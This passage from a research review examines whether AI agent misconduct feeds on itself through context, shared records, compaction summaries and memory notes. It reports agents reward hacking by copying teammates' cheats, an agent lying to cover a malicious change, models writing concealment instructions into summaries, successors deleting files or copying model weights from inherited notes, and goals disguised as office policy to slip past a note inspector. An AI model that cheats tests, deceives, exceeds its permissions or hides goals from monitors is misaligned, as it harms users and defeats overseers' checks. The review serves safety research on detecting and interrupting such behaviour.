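The other nine runs provide some evidence against a strong loop. All ten runs together contained only 19 unauthorized actions, so most of the nine must have had just one or two. In those runs, an unauthorized action did not lead to a long series of them, although some runs may have ended before it could.

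Pressure again explains only part of the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still overstepped. Willison finds the attacks unsurprising given the open internet access and missing filters, but every model had those conditions, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Mythos 5 also continued planted sabotage more often than any other model in the Institute's July evaluation. It may be more easily influenced by its own history, or it may be more willing to misbehave in both settings. The Institute is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

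### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in both incidents read what other agents had written, and this may have affected them more than their own histories did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written specifically to pass that test and told agents to say so if they could not complete the task.

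Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected by the tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
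|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat had by far the largest effect. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

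All 84 agents copied a cheat when the file presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt. The teammate label had a slightly stronger effect, although Menon and colleagues had expected a model's own history to influence it more than another model's. The agents had not written the attempt labeled as their own, so the comparison tests the label rather than a real history.

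Agents were also much more likely to copy a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84). If models respond less to text that people compose for them, experiments that plant such text in a model's history could underestimate how strongly real misconduct leads to more misconduct.

### Permission, method or character

An agent that copies a cheat may have concluded that cheating is allowed, rather than taken on a dishonest persona. When single agents were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file and were not told this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Vaid also measured internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0 is the level when the model works alone and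 1 is the level when it is told that cheating is permitted. Activity was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels.

The file also shows agents how to cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, which hardly counts as permission. In another experiment, the file showed six teammates who all worked honestly and failed the test. The agents reading it had no cheating to copy, but they had learned that honest work would fail, and their rate of cheating still rose from zero to 14%.

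Cheating could carry over to a new task. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, starting from an empty file. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the full conversation being in context.

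This is the closest the experiments come to the loop in a single agent, but the agent's later cheating has two possible causes, because the conversation contained the teammate's cheat and, in most cases, the agent's own earlier one. Deleting one and keeping the other would show which one caused it. The agent also had only one further problem to solve, which is too few to test for entrenchment.

In larger groups, cheating passed from neighbor to neighbor. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six others. One planted agent always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

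### A loop through other agents

A feedback loop through other agents can produce the same rising curve as a loop through a model's own outputs, but it works differently in several ways.

Rare cheating matters more when agents work in a group. An agent that works alone and has a one in 1,000 chance of starting to cheat will almost never read a cheat in its own history. Among 1,200 such agents, the probability that at least one starts is about 70%, and if they share a board, the others can then read what it did.

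The martingale argument also gives less protection when an agent reads text from a group. Under that argument, an ideal predictor's belief in a misaligned persona should not rise on average as it reads its own outputs, but the text that reaches an agent from a group is a biased sample of those outputs. In Vaid's experiments, honest code always failed the faulty test, so everything marked as accepted was a cheat. DeepMind's library likewise kept whatever passed the checker. Selecting and displaying successful cheats will make cheating look more normal than it is.

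Clearing an agent's context ends a loop that runs through its own words, but not one that runs through a shared record. A fresh agent can pick up the cheat as soon as it opens the record, even if the agent that started it stopped running long before.

Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising in context may be correlated across copies of a model. Hundreds of copies that read the same message will tend to react the same way. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are therefore much weaker evidence about how often such an agent goes wrong than 700 independent break-ins would be.

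### Scattered or purposeful failures

Both incidents look purposeful, but people study incidents because they are striking. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures over longer stretches of work usually resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or a series of accidents. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

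**error = bias² + variance**

**error-incoherence = variance / error**

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

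In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then had the models continue from their own outputs. Incoherence rose with each step. Larger models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

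That is evidence against a fixed bad goal that shows up in every run, but not against entrenchment, because the measure compares separate runs and entrenchment would make them differ more. In the earlier worked example, 5% of copies settle on a misaligned persona and act badly in half of their 200 steps, while the others act badly in 1%. With the share of bad steps in each run as the outcome and zero as the target, the incoherence is about 91%. It would be about 12% if the same number of bad acts were scattered at random over all the runs.

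An agent that settles into misconduct after an unlucky early step would therefore count as incoherent, even if it behaved consistently afterward. The Institute's test fits this description. Most of the 122 runs contained no unauthorized actions, and one contained a deception that lasted more than a day. To detect entrenchment, researchers would have to measure consistency within each run as well as between runs.

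*The Hot Mess of AI* also used tasks that had definite right answers and gave models little to gain from dishonesty. A model whose answers to a hard science question vary widely between attempts may still cheat predictably in some situations, as most of Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Comparison runs

A log records what an agent did after its first misstep, but not what it would have done without that misstep. Logs also tend to come from runs that went badly. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and METR's transcripts cover mainly those that used the message board. An agent that considered cheating, gave up and reported that the task was impossible would probably be missing from those transcripts.

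For the Hugging Face attack, researchers could take an agent that has just read about the break-in and run copies of it with its own earlier cheating removed, with the board's messages removed, or with a task it could solve honestly. Comparing them would separate the effects of the agent's history, its peers and the pressure of the task. METR could not run the research model, and OpenAI told it that OpenAI's own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances, but that question was outside the scope of this one.

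The Institute's case would be easier to study. Researchers could rebuild the software project in a sealed environment and restart the Mythos 5 agent many times from just before the public warning. Half of the copies would keep their real history, and the other half would read that someone else had submitted the malicious change. If both groups lied to protect the change, the assigned goal would be enough to explain the cover-up. The agent's own record would be the cause if only the first group lied. Researchers could also give some copies the solution to the original exercise at the restart point to see whether they stopped lying once they no longer needed to.

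## Memory notes, summaries and successors

An agent that works for a day and a half may fill its context several times. Misconduct that persists because the model rereads its own outputs stops once those outputs leave the context, unless something carries it into the next one.

Within a single run, compaction carries earlier outputs forward as shortened text, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes as either a summary or a selection of the original. Between sessions, many agents use a memory file. The agent adds notes with a tool, and the software loads them into the context of every later session. In a handover, a new instance receives whatever its predecessor left behind, which may be the full trajectory, as in Menon and colleagues' investment fund, or only a page of notes.

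### What a summary keeps

Once a summary replaces the original text, every later step depends on it. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that the agent's later behavior can't serve as an independent check on the summary, because it will be consistent with any mistake the summary contains. In one coding run, the summary turned a targeted patch into an order to remove a function's calls everywhere. The agent then made changes the user had never requested, and the mistake persisted without any change of persona.

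Summaries lose some kinds of user constraints much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked whether 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real sessions survived the next summary. About 81% did. The summaries lost only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a lost requirement from the files it has produced, but those files rarely show how the user wanted it to behave. If each summary had an independent 36.8% chance of losing an instruction about what to leave alone, only 16% of those instructions would survive four summaries.

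Misconduct late in a run could also occur without a feedback loop, because a summary left out the limits on the agent's authority. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents had a legitimate task, pressure to finish it and a forbidden action within reach. None of the five models took the forbidden action when given its full history or a summary that kept the limits on its authority. When the summary left those limits out, the agents took it 87% of the time.

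The effect can also build up. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, and that they depended on which model wrote the summary rather than which model acted on it. The agent was losing its rules, not learning from its own misconduct, though an engineer reading such a run could easily mistake this for amplification. Lost rules can't explain how all misconduct begins, however, because in the runs described in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents began to cheat before the first compaction.

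Compaction could help by removing whatever context had moved the model away from its usual persona. Ding and colleagues checked this in donated coding sessions, 42 of which contained at least one compaction. Across all 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 points on a 0-to-3 scale, within the ±0.08 that they had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. In the main session, drift in four Claude models rose after a compaction about as often as it fell.

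Compaction therefore neither reset nor amplified the drift. This is unsurprising if any real working text is enough to make a model's tone more personal, since a summary of coding work is also working text. But the result is about tone, and a summary could preserve a casual tone while omitting any sign of a skipped test, or do the reverse.

Some models have written misaligned text into their own notes and summaries, without an outside attacker supplying it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* cites OpenAI reports from September 2026 in which models wrote unauthorized instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. It also cites an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for its future instances, and the UK AI Security Institute's account of misaligned goals that persisted through compaction. These cases show that this happens,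 but not how often, or whether the agents would have behaved better without the text.

### A goal passed on through memory

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* tests whether agents pass misaligned goals to their successors through memory, using 20 scenarios and 11 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first session, an agent has a misaligned goal that it can't yet achieve, either because it lacks a tool or permission or because the right occasion hasn't come up, but it can write to a memory file. A successor, normally a fresh copy of the same model, then starts an unrelated task with an ordinary system prompt, the memory file and the means to carry out the goal. A run counts as successful propagation if the original agent records the goal and the successor takes a specific misaligned action.

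In one scenario, the original agent treats a folder of documentation as a security risk that should be deleted. It has permission only to read files, so it leaves an instruction in memory to delete the folder. The successor, whose job is to commit some code, finds the instruction and deletes the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating procedures.

The researchers made the original agent misaligned through its system prompt. One version of the prompt stated the goal outright and sometimes suggested recording it for later sessions. A weaker version described only what the agent valued and how it tended to work, so the agent had to come up with the goal and the idea of leaving a note. The researchers used an automated method to search for the most effective prompt for each model and scenario.

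| Runs in which the successor carried out the goal | Prompt stated the goal | Prompt stated only values |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
| Plainly harmful actions, such as copying the model outside the company | 48% | 14% |
| Actions that were wrong in context, such as rewording an email the user had dictated | 68% | 22% |
| Lowest rate for a model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
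| Highest rate for a model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These totals leave out Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

When the original agent had an ordinary prompt, no successor pursued the misaligned goal. Memory was the only connection between the two sessions, so the notes must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence that a misaligned goal can outlast the context it came from. But the researchers supplied the misalignment, even in the weaker version, so the experiment shows how a goal passes between agents but not how a loop starts. They also searched for effective prompts and built an opportunity into every scenario, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

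Misconduct that arises during a task may be harder to pass on, since most of the carryover in Vaid's experiment disappeared when a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes. The predecessors had no hidden goal that required a successor's help, so they had less reason to put a goal in their notes.

### How long the goal lasted

To test whether a goal would fade, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions after the original agent's session and before the successor's. These sessions could add notes to the memory file but not delete any. The file grew considerably in eight combinations of model and scenario, and in five of them the rate of misaligned action stayed close to the highest the researchers thought possible. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each still took the action nearly every time in one scenario, even with about 58 kilobytes (roughly 10,000 words) of other notes in the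 file.

The goal did not last in the other three combinations, which involved the most harmful actions of the eight. One of the intervening Gemini 3.1 Pro sessions added a warning that the instruction was malicious, and later sessions stopped following the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the instruction against its surroundings in the first intervening session and flagged it as suspicious. With GPT-5 Mini, no session explicitly rejected the goal, but the successor acted on it less often as other notes accumulated. A memory file can therefore also carry a correction forward, and each additional session gives an agent another chance to write one.

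The five lasting cases meet one condition for entrenchment, because the misaligned behavior continued after the system prompt that triggered it was gone. They don't meet the second condition, that a return to normal becomes less likely over time, because the rate of misaligned behavior was already near its ceiling and stayed there. The original note also remained in the file throughout, so the goal could persist without any successor renewing it.

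A feedback loop would require successors to add misaligned notes of their own that made later agents worse. Researchers could test for this by letting an agent start cheating without a misaligned prompt, removing whatever caused the cheating, and having each agent in a chain of successors rewrite the notes for the next. If cheating increased along this chain but not along a matching chain that began with an honest agent, the notes would be creating a feedback loop.

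### Following a note or sharing its goal

A successor may carry out a misaligned instruction without having adopted a misaligned persona, simply because it relies on its own notes, as a night-shift nurse relies on the day shift's chart.

The evidence on secrecy is ambiguous. When the original prompt stated the goal, the successor concealed the misaligned action from the user in 53% of successful runs. A judge model assessed concealment by comparing what the successor told the user with what the same model wrote when its memory was empty. Concealment varied widely between scenarios and much less between models. A successor might have kept quiet because it had taken on a secret goal, or because it regarded the action as a routine task not worth reporting.

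The successors' timing points more towards obedience. They attempted the misaligned action in 72% of replays where the situation suited it, but also in 32% of replays where it did not, for example because the permission was still missing or a detector was still active. For the plainly harmful actions, the second figure was 47%. An agent that understood the goal and wanted to achieve it would presumably wait for a better moment more often. However, the rates varied from 0% to 85% across scenarios, so some notes may have conveyed the right conditions much better than others.

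A model's own notes had no special influence on it. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the model to an outside machine in one of eight replays when it had written the notes itself, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written them. The researchers found 12 combinations of note-writer and successor in which the successor was more likely to act when a different model had written the notes. In most of these, the successor acted nearly every time when the researchers planted a misaligned note directly, so the main obstacle was getting a model to write one. A cautious model that rarely records a bad goal can still act on one recorded by a less cautious model.

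Having another language model inspect each note before it entered the file cut propagation by about half. The inspector was given only the note's text. A plan to copy a model to an outside server is easy to recognize as misaligned, but a bad decision can look like an ordinary office policy or a lesson from earlier work, and only someone who knows the case can tell that it is wrong. Checking a note's source doesn't help much either, because the note did come from the company's own agent.

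Removing the memory tool helped more, but agents then wrote their goals into ordinary files with names like "handover" and "standing practice". Successors acted on these goals less often, mainly because they had to come across and open the files during their own work.

### Grievances from overworked agents

In another experiment, the agents began with no misaligned goal and the change came from their work. For *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarized a technical document. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. For the rest, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining why.

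The agents then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the grinding version expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For Sonnet, this still reached 0.6 standard deviations because the answers varied so little. Unequal pay, a rude manager and threats of replacement made no big difference.

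*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* also describes a smaller follow-up, part of a further 320 sessions, in which agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice", and then to carry out the task as given. New agents read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those with notes from overworked agents still shifted in the same direction as the writers had. The article shows the size of this effect only in a chart and calls the follow-up preliminary.

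This comes closer to a full loop than the self-propagation experiment does, because the agents developed the attitude during their work and passed it on in their own words. But the experimenters asked for the notes, and a change in survey answers is far from misconduct. The agents that read the notes also learned that a manager had repeatedly rejected good work without giving a reason. People who read such a complaint might well think worse of the system too. Giving some agents a neutral description of the same treatment, written by someone else, would show whether the agents' own words added anything.

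Some of the agents' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study, which could have encouraged them to act like exploited workers. The readers did not write notes for another generation, so the experiment can't show whether grievances would grow or fade over successive generations.

### When memory loses the character

Memory may preserve a character much less well than a goal. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu (2026) studied AI companions, which are supposed to keep a stable personality and remember their users over many conversations. Wu simulated 2,008 conversations using 27 personas, four models and three kinds of memory. Wu tested the personas with a 102-item questionnaire and judgments of individual replies, and tested recall with 110 questions about what had happened over time.

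No combination of model and memory reliably preserved either the persona or the history. The models answered 44.4% of the recall questions correctly, and on questions about the user's state they did little better than guessing among four options. Questionnaire results often differed from judgments of actual replies, and the results also depended on the evaluator, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of each persona survived. Still, if developers try and fail to keep a friendly companion in character, a harmful persona that nobody is trying to preserve may well disappear too.

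A persona seems to last better when something keeps restating it. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), software refreshed a persona's description from memory at intervals. Refreshing improved every measure of how well models stayed in character when they played the fictional characters that had faded in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues. In 100-turn games of Werewolf, where players accuse and deceive one another, it reduced drift in three of four models. GPT-4o-mini's drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted without refreshing, did very slightly worse.

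A misaligned persona that arises partway through a run has no such description unless the agent writes one. A goal or a bad habit is easier to preserve because it fits in a sentence. If the billing agent leaves a note that the refund tests are unreliable and should be skipped, its successors could keep skipping them for months while otherwise remaining the ordinary Assistant.

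## What interrupts the loop

If an agent's successors stop skipping tests once someone deletes a note from their memory file, the note was causing the problem. Researchers can apply the same logic within a single run by removing the model's history, restating its persona, adjusting its internal activity, retraining it or blocking its actions. The results need careful interpretation, because an intervention can suppress a behavior without removing its cause. A firm instruction not to skip tests might stop the billing agent even if pressure, rather than its own record, had led it to skip them. It would then probably start skipping them again once the instruction was removed.

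### Removing the history

A *sliding window* lets the model read only its most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-sum task with Gemma3 12B, and the model kept an accurate total for longer when the window was smaller. The method suits this task unusually well because the latest total already includes everything before it. An agent moving a billing system would lose its plan and its record of changes once these fell outside the window.

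A smaller window also shortens the context, so hiding old errors may explain only part of the gain. The window stayed in place for the whole run, so we don't know whether the gain would have lasted after the window was removed.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* suggests filtering out many of a model's past replies, since users' messages often don't depend on them. An agent's later steps usually do depend on its earlier ones, so a filter would have to pick out the bad steps. Compaction is not selective enough for this, and it did not reset drift in coding sessions.

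Sinha and colleagues also tried leaving the history in place and telling models to check their previous total before adding each new number. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working did better at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking on had little to gain, because thinking had already removed their self-conditioning. They barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

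Both remedies dealt with wrong sums rather than misconduct. The billing agent could check whether it had skipped a test much more easily than a model can re-add a hundred numbers. These experiments don't show whether it would then report what it found.

### Restating the persona

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse drift after long coding sessions with a short exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an *anchor*. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and another asks for bare commands, with an example. A scripted reply in the model's name follows each. The anchor raised scores for Assistant-like answers almost to the maximum in nearly all 23 models, including those that had hardly drifted.

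The model may simply have been obeying the reminder. The test questions asked about things like its favorite programming language, and the reminder had just told it that it had no aesthetic preferences. When Ding and colleagues used only the reminder, the models gave Assistant-like answers but followed the required command format only about 30% of the time. With only the example, they followed the format about 95% of the time, but their answers about themselves didn't change. If either message had restored the whole Assistant persona, we would expect it to have improved both the answers and the formatting.

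Even irrelevant exchanges helped Sonnet 5 a little, raising its score from 1.54 out of 3 with no intervention to between 1.90 and 2.16. These exchanges were in the same format as the anchor but covered unrelated matters, such as converting kilometers to meters. The anchor itself raised the score to 2.91, and stating its instructions once before the session and again just before the question raised it to 2.99.

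The anchor's effect held steady over about 100 further messages, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. Those messages came from the recorded session, the same kind of text that had produced the drift. The anchor's lasting effect therefore counts against the idea that accumulated replies strongly push the model back toward drift, although the anchor also stayed in the context. Ding and colleagues measured only tone and format, so an anchored agent might still cheat.

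*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tests reminders that are removed after one reply. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns as the persona faded.

The reminders varied in content and timing. Some came on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, and others came whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In one condition, a separate monitor model checked which symptoms had faded or become too strong and wrote a specific correction.

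| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | When the score moved | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona description | When the score moved | 38% | 12.9 |
| Correction of specific behaviors | When the score moved | 87% | 18.9 |

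Intervening only after drift had no clear overall advantage over intervening on a schedule, partly because the student drifted so much that the drift trigger fired about as often as the schedule or more often. Specific corrections worked far better than general reminders. But the monitor saw the judges' ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so some of the 87% probably reflects coaching on the test criteria.

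The reminder's effect faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the second average includes the steep early decline. By then, the reminder was gone, but the in-character reply it had produced was still in the conversation. If a model's latest reply strongly determined its next one, that reply should have kept the model in the student role for longer. As with Lestat, the model's own words were not enough to sustain an assigned character. However, a simulated student is not a misaligned persona, and a character that suits the task better might need less support.

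### Holding the internal state in place

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models within the Assistant's normal range, replaces the internal activity *h* at each chosen layer of the network with

**h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)**

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, *h·v* is the model's position on it and τ is a minimum. With a minimum of 5, a position of 7 stays at 7 and a position of 2 rises to 5. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 responses, close to the Assistant's own average. They capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

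Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful request. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so roughly 30% would still succeed with it. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

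The researchers measured harmful answers here, not just tone, so this is better evidence about misalignment than the anchor. It is still weak evidence about a loop, because an instruction created the harmful persona. With the cap, Qwen kept playing the insider-trading broker but refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap to every token, so they did not learn what happens after it is removed. Lifting it halfway through a conversation would be a good test of the loop. The model would then read its own well-behaved replies alongside the same user messages that had previously led it to misbehave. If it stayed well-behaved for longer than a model that had never been capped, its earlier replies would be helping to keep it well-behaved.

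### Training against bad histories

Training can change how a model responds to a bad history. It could change either *C*, the starting level in Anil and colleagues' power law, or α, the speed of learning from bad examples. Which one it changes matters a great deal for an agent that keeps adding to its own record. In the earlier worked example, the typical probability of a bad answer reached 61% after 256 examples. Doubling *C* would delay that point only to 1,024 examples, while lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 would delay it to about a trillion.

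Standard safety training changed only *C*, but Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training it on about 4,000 examples. Some examples contained dozens of harmful or insulting replies followed by a good one, and they trained the model only on the good one. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

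After 48 examples of the assistant insulting the user, the original model replied appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge. The trained model did so at least 97% of the time. Training also raised the rate of appropriate replies on two sets of harmful requests that the model had not seen in training, from 71% to 99% on one and from about 79% to 96% on the other. On three of the four sets, extra bad examples no longer made the bad answer more likely. On the fourth, they still made it slightly more likely, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that bad answers would start to reappear after about 256 examples, which would need four times the model's maximum context.

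They credit their success to including histories with imitation speaker labels, because the training did not generalize without them. They used one small model and contexts of about 8,000 tokens, much shorter than Anil and colleagues' longest prompts, so the curve could start to fall again with longer histories.

The trained model learned a new labeling rule from examples just as well as the original did, despite Anil and colleagues' worry about in-context learning. A model can apparently learn a task from its context without copying misconduct in it. But judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations.

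The researchers tested this intervention on plainly bad behavior. It changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't wear off during a run. But in the test, the model had to write only one good reply after someone else's bad ones. The researchers didn't test whether it would keep behaving well afterwards, or whether it would resist a bad history it had produced itself while using tools.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), which proposes another training method, includes a test that resembles the billing agent's false log entry. The model receives a complete problem, then a reply in its own name containing a wrong answer and a claim to have checked the calculation. The user then asks for the final answer. To answer correctly, the model must go back to the problem instead of trusting the claim attributed to it. Researchers could test agents in a similar way by planting a log entry that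 all the tests pass, then asking for a status report.

### Recovery without help

Models sometimes correct themselves unprompted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while pushing their internal activity towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, though it still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

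Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. It therefore corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without the push, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses. These counts exclude cases where a model drifted back to the subject without saying so.

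McKenzie and colleagues then studied whether the model noticed the problem separately from whether it stayed on topic afterwards. To study noticing, they removed the push and began the model's answer in fresh runs with the opening of an earlier off-topic response. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% of comparable runs under the push. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under the push. So reading its own bad text was enough to make the model correct itself in some runs, the opposite of what self-conditioning predicts. However, the openings came from responses that the model had originally gone on to correct, so the problem may have been unusually easy to spot.

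To study staying on the subject, they scored what the model wrote while the push continued, using 447 episodes of self-correction:

| Text before the scored passage | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matching length, written without the push | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text in the context helped the model stay relevant, so self-conditioning can also sustain a recovery. This effect accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet explain the rest. The wording of the correction may have been especially helpful, or other processes inside the model may have counteracted the push. Some of the difference could also come from selection, since the last row uses only responses in which the model had already corrected itself.

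Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. This worked better than Sinha and colleagues' instruction to check sums, perhaps because a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is easier to spot than a false log entry, which can look exactly like a true one.

McKenzie and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. A developer who trains an agent to admit its mistakes would therefore need to check that it also fixes them.

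McKenzie and colleagues tested a push towards irrelevant subjects, but not one towards dishonesty or harm. The push continued until the end of each response, so the experiment shows that a model can partly recover while the cause of the problem is still present. It doesn't show whether the recovery would carry over to later turns.

### Checking each action

A separate program can stop a bad action before the agent carries it out. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such program, DeAction, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It uses a language model to approve clearly suitable actions quickly and examine the rest more closely. If an action seems unrelated to the user's request or likely to cause harm, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which can revise the action up to three times.

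DeAction doesn't need to see the agent's thinking, which may be an advantage. METR's transcript-reading model tended to adopt the agent's point of view, and a checker has less opportunity to do that if it never sees the agent's justifications for, say, skipping a test.

Ning and colleagues tested the detector on 2,264 human-labeled steps, 1,000 of them misaligned. Using GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps, and 89.9% of its warnings were correct. More than half of the misaligned steps followed malicious instructions placed on the screen, and these were the easiest to catch. The agent's own missteps were harder to detect, though they matter most for a loop. They are rare in normal runs, so the researchers created more by inserting unintended side tasks into ordinary trajectories.

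Misaligned actions were also much more common in this benchmark than they are likely to be in ordinary use. The results imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of acceptable actions. At that rate, if only one action in 100 were misaligned, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms.

In live tests with planted malicious instructions, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent from 60% to 6%, with similar reductions for two other agents. The agents' success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Across both kinds of test, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents replaced 78% of the flagged actions with ones it accepted, usually at the first attempt. DeAction itself judged the replacements, so the true rate of correction could be lower. Still, the agents could usually change a particular action after receiving a specific objection to it.

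DeAction checked every step, so these results don't show whether a correction improves an agent's behavior once the checking stops. To find out, researchers could block only an agent's first misaligned action, switch the checker off, and compare the rest of the run with copies in which that action went through. They would need to restore any files the action changed and delete DeAction's explanation from the context, since the explanation alone could improve later behavior. If the loop is real, agents whose first misaligned action was blocked should misbehave less for the rest of the run.
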